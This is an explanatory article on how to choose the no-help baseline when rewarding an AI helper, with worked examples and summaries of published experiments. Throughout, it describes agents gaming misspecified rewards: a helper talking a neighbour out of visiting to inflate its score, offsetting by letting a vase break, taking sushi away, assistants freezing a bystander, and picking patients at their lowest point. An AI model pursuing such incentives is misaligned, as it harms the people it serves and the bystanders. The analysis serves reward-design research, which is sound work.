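# Choosing the no-help baseline: what to compare with when rewarding an agent for helping someone

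## What a helping reward measures and where the baseline enters

A helping reward is a score that a designer gives an artificial agent (the helper) for making a person or another agent (the beneficiary) better off. To calculate it, the designer compares how well the beneficiary fares with how well the beneficiary would have fared without the help, which is the no-help baseline. In most versions nobody can observe the baseline, because the help did take place, so the designer has to decide what "without the help" means and then estimate the outcome. Several definitions are sensible, but they can give the same act very different scores, and agents trained on different ones may learn different habits.

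### Rewards, policies and counterfactuals

Helping rewards are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A very simple policy for a helper could be to bring food whenever the beneficiary has not eaten that day. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time, so actions followed by high reward become more frequent and the rest become rarer. The agent never sees a list of correct actions, so the designer has to convey everything they want through the reward, and any mistake in the reward formula also shapes the policy.

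A counterfactual is a situation that did not happen. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) describes the counterfactual that matters for rewarding an agent as the same moment without that agent's action. Someone who says "your lift saved me half an hour" is making this kind of comparison, between the morning that happened and one without the lift, but doesn't say how they would otherwise have travelled. The lift saved a lot of time if they would have walked, and perhaps none if a taxi was waiting outside. Much of the disagreement about the no-help baseline is about details like this.

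### Why a designer might pay for the difference

If the helper's reward were simply the beneficiary's welfare, with no baseline subtracted, much of it would have nothing to do with the helper. Most people with flu get better, so a helper that did nothing all week would still collect a high reward. Moghaddasi makes the same complaint about teams of agents that share a single reward, because an agent receives the same amount whether its action was useful, redundant or ineffective. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), a paper on dividing up the credit for an outcome, calls the agent's causal effect "skill" and the effect of its environment "luck". Subtracting a baseline is an attempt to remove the luck from the reward.

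There is also some experimental evidence that agents learn better from a difference. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, simulated 168 agents that each chose one night of the week to visit a bar, where a night went badly if too few or too many turned up. In one version, every agent received the whole group's score. In another, each received the group's score minus the score the group would have had if that agent had picked no night. Both versions eventually reached the best possible result, but the agents with the group score took five times as long when only one night counted, and more than thirty times as long when all seven did, because everyone else's choices obscured the effect of their own.

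Results from Moghaddasi's firefighting simulation also support this. Eight agents fought a spreading fire, and the average burn score (a measure of burning across the map, where lower is better) fell from 26.6% under a shared reward to 20.9% when each agent was rewarded for the burning its own work had prevented. Rewarding each agent instead for the cells it treated on or beside the fire did worse in all eight pairs of runs, so making the reward individual does not account for the gain. Similarly, when Wolpert and colleagues split each night's score evenly among the agents who attended, the group's results got worse over time.

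Both experiments ran in simulators where the missing outcome was easy to compute, and they scored a team rather than a person in need of help. They give fair reason to think that a difference can be a better training signal than a total, but little evidence about which difference a helper should learn from.

### The general form

Every version of the helping reward starts from the same subtraction:

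R = W − b

- R is the reward the helper receives.
- W is the beneficiary's welfare, a number for how well the beneficiary fares. Measuring it is a hard problem in its own right, but the problem of the baseline would remain even if someone solved it.
- b is the no-help baseline, the welfare the beneficiary is supposed to have had without the helper's help.

Rewarding welfare alone is the special case b = 0. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) likewise treats a team's shared reward as a difference reward with nothing subtracted.

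The formula is a signed difference, so a helper that leaves someone worse off than b receives a negative reward. If b is 5 and the beneficiary ends at 3, R is −2. A designer could instead use the clipped benefit, max(0, W − b), which ignores losses, and the same helper would then receive 0. Whether to clip is a separate decision from the choice of b, though the two are easy to confuse.

A baseline is a point of comparison and need not be a standard of good conduct. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) gives the basic reason for having one, which is that good and bad only become meaningful against some reference. Replying to a reader of *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Vika (2020) explained that the baseline represents what happens by default and is used to filter out effects the agent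 did not cause. If the beneficiary would have starved without help, starvation is the baseline, but using it in the formula does not mean recommending it. Some designers want to compare with a standard instead, such as an ordinary level of service. They can do so, but they are then measuring something other than the agent's effect.

### Where the candidate baselines come from

Some of these baselines come from research on side effects. Its stock example is an agent whose task is to get from one point to another as fast as possible, with a vase in the way. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract from the agent's task reward a penalty for how far the world has moved from a baseline state, so they had to define that baseline. It might be the room as the agent found it, or the room as it would be now if the agent had done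 nothing. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call the baseline a "default world" and note that the intuitive ways of defining it all have shortcomings. These baselines need to be re-examined before anyone uses them in a helping reward, because a penalized agent does best, other things equal, by ending up close to the baseline, whereas a helper does best by ending up far above it.

The other candidates come from research on credit assignment, the problem of working out what one member of a team added to a joint result. The standard tool is the difference reward, the team's score minus the score it would have had without that member's action. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) calculate the second score by replacing the member's action with a default action and leaving everyone else's actions unchanged. They warn that the choice of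 default can be problematic. Their formula is a helping reward if the team's score is the beneficiary's welfare.

### Ana, Ben and the helper

Ana is recovering from an illness. Her welfare is 4 when the helper begins, on a scale where higher is better. If nobody did anything, it would rise to 5. If the helper only made a routine reminder call and her neighbour Ben stayed away, it would rise to 6. Without a helper, Ben would step in and bring it to 8. In fact, the helper does much more than make a reminder call and brings it to 9. Ben sees that she is well cared for and stays at home. If he had come over to help too, her welfare would still have reached 9.

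So W is 9, and nobody disputes it. The reward still depends on what the designer subtracts.

| Baseline | b | R = 9 − b | Question behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 4 | 5 | How much better off is Ana than when the helper began? |
| Nobody acts | 5 | 4 | How much better off is she than if everyone had left her alone? |
| Default action | 6 | 3 | How much more did the helper achieve than a routine call would have? |
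| Ben steps in | 8 | 1 | How much better off is she because there was a helper at all? |

All of these scores are calculated correctly. The starting-state score compares Ana with herself at an earlier moment, so it includes the one point she would have recovered anyway. All the other scores compare two courses of events at the same moment. The default-action score also depends on which default the designer chooses, and a designer who expected more of the helper than a phone call would give the same result a lower score. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures both benefit and harm this way, comparing what a user received with what the user would have received if the agent had taken some default action.

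The gap between 4 and 1 is the most likely to surprise readers. Both baselines remove the helper, and they differ only in what Ben does. If Ben acts as he did on the day, he stays home and Ana gets to 5, but if he can respond to the helper's absence, he comes over and she gets to 8. "Had the helper done nothing" could mean either. Wolpert and colleagues left such responses out of their subtraction and considered this a strength, since a designer can then compute the baseline without knowing how everyone else would have reacted. However, the baseline may then describe a world that could never have come about.

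Something like Ben's response also occurs in software. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several regional agents pass their findings to another agent that writes the final report. To measure one regional agent's contribution, the researchers removed its findings and had the writing agent redo the report. They note that the difference in reward depended partly on how well the writing agent could compensate for the missing findings. A regional agent could therefore earn a low score for good work because the writing agent managed well without it, which is roughly the helper's position when Ben is next door.

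In the table, a helper on the starting-state baseline can earn 5 points and a helper with Ben's 8 as the baseline can earn only 1, but both have the same reason to learn to give their full help. Suppose the helper is choosing between its full help, which takes Ana to 9, and the routine call, which takes her to 6. The two options earn 5 and 2 under the starting-state baseline, and 1 and −2 with Ben's 8 as the baseline, so full help is ahead by three points either way. Subtracting a number that the helper's own choice cannot change does not change the order of its options, as Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari state for difference rewards in general in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*.

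The size of the score matters for other purposes, such as deciding whether to keep the helper. Suppose running it costs the equivalent of two points of Ana's welfare. The helper looks worth the money if its score is 5, 4 or 3, but not if its score is 1. The 1 is the relevant figure for this decision because Ben really would have come, though it leaves out the burden on Ben of coming over. If a designer only wants the helper to do its best for Ana, the choice among the four baselines matters much less, as long as they stay fixed. But the helper may be able to change them. If it had persuaded Ben beforehand that he never needed to trouble himself about Ana, the outcome without the helper would have been 5 instead of 8, and the helper's score would have risen from 1 to 4 with Ana no better off.

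## Rewarding the beneficiary's welfare with no baseline

If the helper's reward is Ana's welfare, with nothing subtracted, it gains nothing by talking Ben out of his visits, because her welfare reaches 9 either way. More generally, it can't raise its reward by making the outcome without its help worse. That is a good part of the case for having no baseline. The reward also measures what the designer wants, which is for Ana to fare well, and nobody has to decide what "without the help" means or forecast a week that never took place.

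A training reward affects the helper only through comparisons between courses of action, and whatever would have happened anyway adds the same amount to the reward for each. The usual objection, that rewarding welfare with no baseline also rewards luck and other people's work, would be a good reason not to pay a contractor this way, but it doesn't apply to training.

### Why a fixed baseline drops out

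The proof takes a few lines. Write E_π[W] for the beneficiary's expected welfare when the helper follows policy π. With a baseline subtracted, the helper's expected reward is

E_π[W − b] = E_π[W] − E[b]

The last term has no π because, by assumption, nothing the helper does affects b. Now compare π with any other policy π′. The gap between their expected rewards is

(E_π[W] − E[b]) − (E_π′[W] − E[b]) = E_π[W] − E_π′[W]

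Subtracting the baseline b lowers every policy's reward by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. If the helper collects a reward every day, the baseline cancels on each day and therefore in the total.

The baseline can vary, as long as the helper has no influence over it. For example, it can be high in weeks when Ana's illness is mild and low when it is severe. The baseline can also be inaccurate. If a designer subtracts 8 when the true figure is 5, the helper's score is wrong, but the same policy is still best.

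Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, put the result in terms of teams. A "world utility" G scores what the whole team achieves, and each agent learns from a private reward of its own. They call a private reward a difference utility if it has the form

U = G(everyone's moves) − D(the other agents' moves)

and they call a system factored if each agent's private reward always ranks its own moves in the same order as G does, given what the others do. Every difference utility is factored, because D is a constant once the other agents have moved. D corresponds to the no-help baseline, and setting it to zero, which gives every agent G itself, also leaves the system factored.

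### Signal and noise

A reward can have the right best policy and still be hard to learn from. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, measure this with a ratio they call learnability:

learnability = (change in the reward when only the agent's own behaviour varies) ÷ (change in the reward when only the rest of the system varies)

The numerator is the signal and the denominator is the noise, which is large when a big team shares one reward. D stays the same when only the agent's behaviour varies, so subtracting it can change the noise but not the signal.

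Suppose Ana's illness is mild in half of all weeks and severe in the rest. Full help brings her welfare to 12 in a mild week and 6 in a severe one. A routine call brings it to 9 or 3, and with no help it would be 8 or 2. Full help is always worth three points more than the call. But a helper that tries the call in a mild week and full help in a severe one receives 9 and then 6, which makes the call look better. It needs many weeks to average out the differences in severity. If the designer subtracts the no-help outcome for each week, full help always earns 4 and the call always earns 1, so the helper can tell that full help is better after trying each once.

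A baseline makes learning easier only if it rises and falls with the luck. Subtracting a flat 5 every week would not help, because the rewards would still differ by six points between mild and severe weeks. A baseline that fluctuated for unrelated reasons would make learning harder.

The effect can be large when many agents share a score. Tumer and Wolpert tested it on the problem of choosing a subset of faulty measuring devices whose errors average out as close to zero as possible. Each device had its own agent, which decided whether to include it. With 100 devices, agents that received the group's score learned poorly and did worse than a simple search that kept any random change that improved the result. Agents did best when the designers subtracted the average score expected across the agent's own possible moves. With 1,000 devices, these agents outperformed the simple search by a factor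 of about twenty. Agents trained with a cruder subtraction, the score expected if the agent's move were replaced by one fixed move, did not exploit the larger stock in the same way, so the choice of D matters for learning even though it never changes the best move.

Wolpert and colleagues found a similar gap when agents had to pack 20 items into as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents whose reward included a subtracted term averaged 3.32 bins, while agents rewarded with the plain group score averaged 7.84. The subtraction brought 72% of runs within one bin of the best result, compared with none of the runs without it.

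These experiments had between 20 and 1,000 agents learning at once. A single helper helping one person faces much less noise from other learners, so a baseline would probably benefit it less. Many learning algorithms also subtract a running estimate of the expected reward in each situation, which removes some of the effect of luck without requiring a definition of "no help". The case for b = 0 is therefore fairly strong for a lone helper with plenty of training data.

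### When a baseline does change what the helper learns

The proof requires that the helper cannot influence b and that the designer subtracts the same b, in full, from every option. There are four ways for this to fail:

- The helper's earlier actions affect b, as they do if it talks Ben out of visiting.
- The reward clips losses, so the subtraction stops at zero.
- The helper chooses whose welfare counts toward its score. Different people have different baselines, so b no longer cancels, and with no baseline the helper does best by attaching itself to someone who will fare well anyway.
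- The helper weighs the reward against a cost of taking part, and earns nothing if it stays out.

When helping lowers the helper's own score, a reward with no baseline can lead it to help even if the benefit is smaller than the loss. Suppose that the helper loses 2 points by taking part and brings Ana to 9, while Ben would bring her to 8 on his own. With no baseline, taking part earns 9 − 2 = 7 and staying out earns 0, so the helper takes part and loses 2 points to make Ana one point better off. With b = 8, taking part earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the helper stays out. The designer could also solve this without a baseline by rewarding the helper for Ana's welfare even when it stays out. Staying out would then earn 8, which is more than 7. The same problem arises over time. A helper that is rewarded for Ana's welfare each day she is in its care, and gets nothing after she leaves, has a reason to keep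 her there.

With clipping, it is the reward with a baseline that goes wrong. Suppose the helper can choose between a safe act, which gives a welfare of 6, and a gamble, which gives 10 or 0 with equal chance. The gamble has an expected welfare of 5, so the safe act is better by one point. Under the signed difference it stays one point ahead whatever b is. Under the clipped benefit, for any b from 0 to 6, the expected rewards are

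- safe act: 6 − b
- gamble: ½ × (10 − b) + ½ × 0 = 5 − b/2

The gamble earns more than the safe act when 5 − b/2 is greater than 6 − b, that is, when b is above 2. Once b reaches 6, the safe act earns nothing, while the gamble still earns something until b reaches 10.

| b | Safe act, signed | Gamble, signed | Safe act, clipped | Gamble, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
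| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 8 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

A helper rewarded with the clipped benefit would learn to gamble because the reward ignores losses below the baseline b. When b is 5, the helper earns zero whether the beneficiary ends at 5 or at 0, even though the beneficiary is worse off at 0. With no baseline (b = 0), clipping has no effect as long as welfare never falls below zero, and the helper learns the safe act. A designer who insists on ignoring losses is therefore better off with no baseline than with a realistic one.

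### Adding a share of someone else's reward

Dropping the baseline leaves the designer with the choice of W, and the experiments on baseline-free rewards are mostly about that choice. A simple design adds a weighted share of other agents' rewards to the helper's own. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, write the reward of agent i in a group of n agents as

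R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) × (the sum of the other agents' r)

Here r is the reward each agent gets from its own aims, and λ is the agent's level of altruism. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the others, at 1 it gives their average reward the same weight as its own, and at −1 it gains when they lose. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the others' rewards would not change the agent's best policy, but changing λ can, because λ sets how much of its own reward the agent will give up for them.

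The formula only helps people if r is right. Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this in a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of them on shift at a time. One chef earned reward for cooking, one for delivering dishes, and one for both, and all were slightly antisocial. A learning algorithm observed the chefs and estimated what each one wanted. An AI partner then took one chef's place, with λ set by the researchers.

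When the estimates came from all three pairings of chefs, the human-like partner did almost as well as with an AI that knew the true rewards. These estimates had an error of 0.025, on a scale where random guessing would score 1. An older method, which had data from only one pairing, had an error of 0.450. With its estimates, raising λ did not help the partner and sometimes hurt it, because the AI put more weight on something the partner did not want. A baseline would not have fixed this, since the mistake was in W.

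### Rewarding choice and empowerment

A designer who does not know what the beneficiary wants can reward the helper for giving the beneficiary more options. In an early version, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, rewarded a helper for the number of different states the beneficiary could reach within a set number of steps. They based this on a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, actions that keep more future states within reach are better for most possible goals. More options should therefore help most beneficiaries, though this is not guaranteed for a person with a particular goal.

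In one of their tests, the beneficiary could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this when it counted states far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In another layout, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, and some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance. They got more reward by keeping the beneficiary out because a dead end offers few options.

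Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested a task with no map, in which the helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers who each wanted only two of the kinds. When the helper gave them out at random, 33.6% of the consumers' attempts to consume a resource failed. The rate was 8.1% for a helper trained on the consumers' actual rewards, and between 7.1% and 8.2% for helpers trained only on the consumers' options. The differences between the trained helpers mean little, because results varied far more than that from run to run. Options were a good substitute for welfare in this task, but not in the dead end. Subtracting a fixed baseline would not stop the helper from standing in the corridor entrance in the dead-end task, because blocking would still be its best policy.

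Counting reachable states also ignores who controls the outcome. If a stranger pushes someone in a wheelchair around a city at random, that person might end up in many places but has no say in which. Empowerment accounts for this by measuring how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next, so it is high only when their choices affect the outcome.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants built on language models. They cut each finished program off at a random point and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of text was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation that was still predictable enough and to stop there. This training did not use an empowerment score as a reward in reinforcement learning. A programmer has little influence on how the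 program turns out when typing lines that anyone could have guessed, so the assistant should write those lines and hand back control at the next real decision.

When a language model played the programmer, an assistant trained this way led to correct solutions on 17.6% of 554 contest problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative built on the same model. Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study in which 18 people compared the new assistant with an untrained version limited to short suggestions. Of these participants, 78% said they would enjoy the new assistant more in practice. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the untrained version's. The new assistant also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333. All the problems were small programming exercises, so the method may work less well on ordinary software,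 where the predictable parts are harder to identify.

Finding out which assistant people preferred required no baseline. But it is hard to tell from the study whether either assistant was better than none, because participants spent 25 minutes on a problem alone before trying it again with each assistant. Any improvement could have come from practice.

### When helping one person costs another

A reward for one person's welfare or empowerment gives the helper no reason to protect anyone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured the consequences in 400 randomly generated layouts on a small grid. A user and a bystander each walked toward changing goals while an assistant moved boxes that could block their way. The researchers trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They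 counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. There were 100 layouts for each level of ability:

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment reward | Bystander disempowered, goal-inference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
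| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two rewards gave similar results for the weaker assistants but very different ones for the stronger. Greater ability did not always increase harm, but it made the harm much worse under the goal-inference reward. The 96% came from assistants that repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements counted as interference under the goal-inference reward, and freezing stopped them. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the assistant had less to gain from freezing anyone.

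Subtracting a fixed baseline from the user's score would not help the bystander, for the same reason that it would not unblock the corridor. W has to include the bystander. Yang and colleagues tried this by rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which amounts to the weighted-share formula with equal weights. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result. The method does not determine how much the user should give up, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

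Neither training reward had a baseline, but the researchers needed one to decide whether the bystander had lost anything. They compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random, and this choice affects the answer. In some layouts the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box and let the bystander out. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost little or nothing.

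## Comparing with the starting state or with the helper doing nothing

Research on side effects usually compares an agent's results with what would have happened if it had done nothing, or with the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues defined these comparisons precisely enough to use in a reward for helping, and tested how agents behave under each.

### Three baselines

Write s_t for the state of the world at step t, and s_0 for its state when the helper began. Write s_t^(k) for the state the world would have reached at step t if the helper had acted as it really did up to step k and done nothing from then on. If W(s) is the beneficiary's welfare in state s, the baselines are:

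| Baseline | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | b = W(s_0) | Welfare when the helper began |
| Initial inaction | b = W(s_t^(0)) | Welfare now if the helper had done nothing since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | b = W(s_t^(t−1)) | Welfare now if the helper had done nothing in place of its latest action only |

Krakovna and colleagues define "doing nothing" as a special action that has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. Such an action is easy to include in a simulator, but it may be a poor default elsewhere, such as when the agent is driving a car.

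Suppose the helper visits Ana on Monday and Tuesday, and her welfare rises from 4 to 9 by Tuesday evening. It would have been 7 with Monday's visit alone and 5 with no visits. The reward on Tuesday evening is 5 compared with the starting state, 4 compared with no visits (initial inaction) and 2 compared with Monday's visit alone (stepwise inaction). The stepwise reward is the smallest because its baseline already includes the benefit of Monday's visit. Designers usually add inaction rollouts to the stepwise comparison so that it also covers delayed effects. These rollouts forecast what would follow from each state if the helper did nothing more.

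### The sushi and the vase

In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent's reward at each step was

task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers tried several measures of distance. "Unreachability" is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. "Relative reachability" is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, and "attainable utility" is the average change in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

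Two of their tests used a small grid with a conveyor belt. In the first, the belt carried a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who would eat it when it arrived. The agent only had to reach a goal square, and could do so just as fast without touching the dish. Under the starting-state baseline, agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty learned to take the dish off the belt. The starting state included an uneaten dish, so these agents would lose reward if the person ate it. This is interference, in which an agent blocks a change it did not cause. Under both inaction baselines, the agents left the dish alone because the person eats it in the baseline too.

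The unreachability penalty was an exception because nothing the agent did could bring back the exact starting state. The penalty stayed at its maximum throughout, so it gave the agent no reason to interfere.

In the second test, the belt carried a vase that would break when it reached the end, and the agent earned a reward of 50 for taking it off. A simplified example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agent loses 1 for each step on which the vase is whole in one of the compared states and broken in the other, and 15 steps remain after the vase would break. Once the agent has taken the vase off and collected the 50, it can leave the vase safe or put it back on the belt to break.

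| Baseline | Leave the vase safe | Put it back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 35 |
| Initial inaction | 35 | 50 |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 49 | 48 |

Under initial inaction, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent loses 1 on every remaining step that the vase is intact, and it does better by letting the vase break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, meaning that an agent undoes its own effects to return to the baseline. The stepwise agent loses 1 for taking the vase off and another 1 for putting it back, so it has no reason to put it back.

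The results mostly followed this pattern. Every version with the starting-state or stepwise baseline left the vase safe. With the initial-inaction baseline, the outcome depended on the distance measure. Every measure that penalized gains as well as losses led to offsetting. Measures that penalized only losses avoided offsetting if they also ignored how many steps it takes to reach a state. An agent that has taken the vase off the belt can still break it, so under those measures it has no loss to undo.

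*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) found the same difference between the baselines using its own penalty. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent left the vase safe but interfered in another test by stopping a moving pallet. With the initial inaction baseline, it let the pallet pass but put the vase back. The agreement is reassuring, but both papers used tiny worlds built to bring out these behaviours, and Krakovna and colleagues computed the inaction outcomes with a perfect model of the world.

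Krakovna later changed her mind about offsetting. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, she gave the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and ought to close it on the way out. Under the stepwise baseline, the open door becomes the new default once the agent opens it, so the agent loses reward for closing it. Under initial inaction, the door is closed in the baseline, so closing it returns it to its baseline state. For this reason, she no longer favoured the stepwise baseline. She attributed the vase result partly to the task reward, which the agent received once for the rescue and did not lose when the vase broke. In her first version of the test, the agent put the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. Rewarding the agent at every step when the vase is whole would remove the incentive.

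Naiff and Goel also think that some short-term offsetting is desirable. They are more worried about an agent that reverses changes from long ago, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

### From a distance to a gain

Turning these penalties into a helping reward takes only a small change in the mathematics. Krakovna and colleagues write penalties such as relative reachability in the general form

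penalty = sum over x of w_x × f(V_x(baseline state) − V_x(actual state))

Each x is a source of value, w_x is its weight, and f turns the difference into a penalty. To get a helping reward, take the beneficiary's welfare as the only source of value, let f leave the difference as it is, and subtract the result. What remains is W − b. The choice of f matters a great deal:

| Score | Welfare 2 below b | Welfare equal to b | Welfare 2 above b |
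|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on any change | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Penalty on losses only | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed difference | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clipped benefit | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With the signed difference, the starting-state and initial inaction baselines lead to the same best policy for a given beneficiary. The helper cannot change W(s_0), which was settled before it acted, or W(s_t^(0)), which is the welfare if it never acts. Like any fixed baseline, both therefore cancel when the designer compares two policies. This argument does not cover the stepwise baseline, which can change with the helper's earlier actions.

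Suppose the vase belongs to Ana and adds 3 to her welfare on every step when it is whole. If the helper leaves it safe, it earns 3 a step under initial inaction and 0 under the starting state. If the helper puts it back, it earns 0 and −3 respectively once the vase has broken. Leaving the vase safe is better by 3 a step under both baselines, so the helper no longer has an incentive to offset. It also has no incentive to interfere, provided that W counts a meal as good for the person who eats it, because it then earns more when the person gets the sushi, even under the starting-state baseline.

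Both problems can return if the designer gets another part of the reward wrong. A helper that is rewarded only once, at the moment of rescue, has no reason to preserve the result, as in the original vase test. A poor choice of W can bring back interference. On AXRP, Krakovna pointed out that an agent rewarded for keeping many states reachable has a reason to take away someone's sandwich, because eating it removes every option that involves the sandwich. Rewarding a helper for the beneficiary's options, as Franzmeyer and colleagues did, carries a similar risk.

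Initial inaction would no longer stop the helper from taking the sushi away. Suppose W measures options and is 10 while the sushi is uneaten and 7 afterwards. Under initial inaction b is 7, because the person eats the sushi if the helper does nothing. An agent that is only penalized for losses gets 0 whether it takes the sushi away or not, so it has no reason to interfere. A helper rewarded with the signed difference gets 3 for taking the sushi and 0 for leaving it. The baseline prevented interference in the gridworld because the agent gained nothing by exceeding it, but a helping reward is meant to reward exceeding it. The designer would have to prevent the interference by changing W instead.

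Avoiding interference and helping someone are very different aims. Under Krakovna's later definition, an agent has no incentive to interfere if doing nothing is its best policy when it has no task reward. A good helper should fail this test whenever someone needs help.

The signed difference also makes chance easier to handle. If a person has a one in ten chance of walking in and eating some food, an impact penalty should compare with what would have happened on that particular day. On a day when the person would have come, the agent should leave the food for them, and on any other day destroying it is a side effect. Krakovna had no satisfactory way to make this comparison outside a simulator. A helping reward can instead compare with the average outcome without help, because this doesn't change which policy is best.

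### A rescue experiment with the stepwise baseline

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, gave one agent both a penalty and a signed gain, each calculated against the stepwise baseline. Their experiment is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 per step. It could also smash vats, some of which had a person inside, but it received no reward from the environment for a rescue.

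The incentive to rescue came from an estimate of the trapped person's situation. Tong and colleagues generated a set of random reward functions, and the agent learned from its own experience how much each action was worth under each of them. They then applied these estimates to the other person's state:

rescue reward = average over i of [Q_i(other's state, action) − Q_i(other's state, doing nothing)]

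Q_i is the estimated value under random reward function i, including future rewards. The difference is signed, while the side-effect penalty makes the same comparison for the agent's own state but counts only losses.

These are the shares of runs, late in training, in which the agent rescued the person:

| Reward | Vat near the agent's shortest route | Vat off to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own task only | 98.7% | 0.0% |
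| Task and side-effect penalty | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Task and rescue reward | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With only its own task to do, the agent smashed the vat near its route because that was the quickest way through. The penalty stopped it from smashing vats and so from rescuing anyone, while the signed gain made it go out of its way to help. The penalty was still useful when nobody needed rescuing. In one layout with an empty vat in the way, 99.2% of vats survived under the full reward, compared with 0.7% without the penalty.

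Tong and colleagues argue that an agent compared with the starting state could lose reward for changes it did not cause, and that under initial inaction, penalties or incentives from one act could keep accumulating. They favor the stepwise baseline because it counts the effects of each action once and doesn't penalize an agent that does nothing. Their experiments varied the rewards and the layouts but not the baseline, so the results don't test these reasons. The trapped person and the vats also stayed as they were unless the agent acted, so the starting state and initial inaction would have given almost the same comparison.

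The worry about accumulation is also weaker for a helping reward than for a penalty. Suppose the helper has time either to fit a handrail, which makes Ana one point better off every day for ten days, or to bring a treat, which makes her two points better off for one day. With a daily reward under initial inaction, the helper earns 10 for the rail and 2 for the treat. Under a stepwise baseline applied only to the current day, it earns 1 for the rail on the first day and nothing afterwards, because the rail is already part of the next day's baseline. It still earns 2 for the treat, so it learns to bring treats. Tong and colleagues reduce this problem by using estimates of future value, but the reward then depends on how good those estimates are.

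### Choosing whom to help

The starting-state and initial inaction baselines lead to different behaviour when the helper can choose whom to help. For example, it may have time to help only one of two people, with a score that depends only on the person it helps.

| | Start | Without help | With help | Score, starting state | Score, initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
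| Person 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Under the starting-state baseline, the helper picks person 1, who would have recovered almost completely anyway. Under the initial-inaction baseline, it picks person 2. Helping person 2 does more good overall, because it leaves the two people at 8 and 7, a total of 15, while helping person 1 leaves them at 9 and 3, a total of 12. A reward with no baseline would also favour person 1, by 9 to 7.

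The starting-state score has two parts:

with help − start = (with help − without help) + (without help − start)

The first part is the effect of the help. The second is the change that would have happened anyway, which is 5 for person 1 and 0 for person 2. A helper trained on the total will look for people who are about to get better and avoid people in decline. If someone would fall from 6 to 2 without help but only to 5 with it, the help leaves them three points better off, but the helper's starting-state score is −1. Much of the care of very old or terminally ill people would score badly for the same reason.

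The second part tends to be positive because people often ask for help when they are at a low point. Suppose someone's welfare varies from week to week around an average of 6, and they call for help when it drops to 3. A few weeks later it will probably be back near 6 whatever the helper does, because an unusually low or high measurement tends to be followed by one closer to the average (regression to the mean). A useless helper that starts in the bad week would earn about 3 points under the starting-state baseline. These points don't harm its training once it is committed to that person, but if it can choose its cases or when to start, it will learn to start when people are at their worst.

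A designer can keep the starting state as the baseline and still solve the selection problem by scoring the helper on the combined welfare of everyone it could have served. The two people start with a combined welfare of 6, so the helper earns 12 − 6 = 6 for choosing person 1 and 15 − 6 = 9 for choosing person 2. This requires measuring the welfare of people the helper never visits, which may be impractical in a large population.

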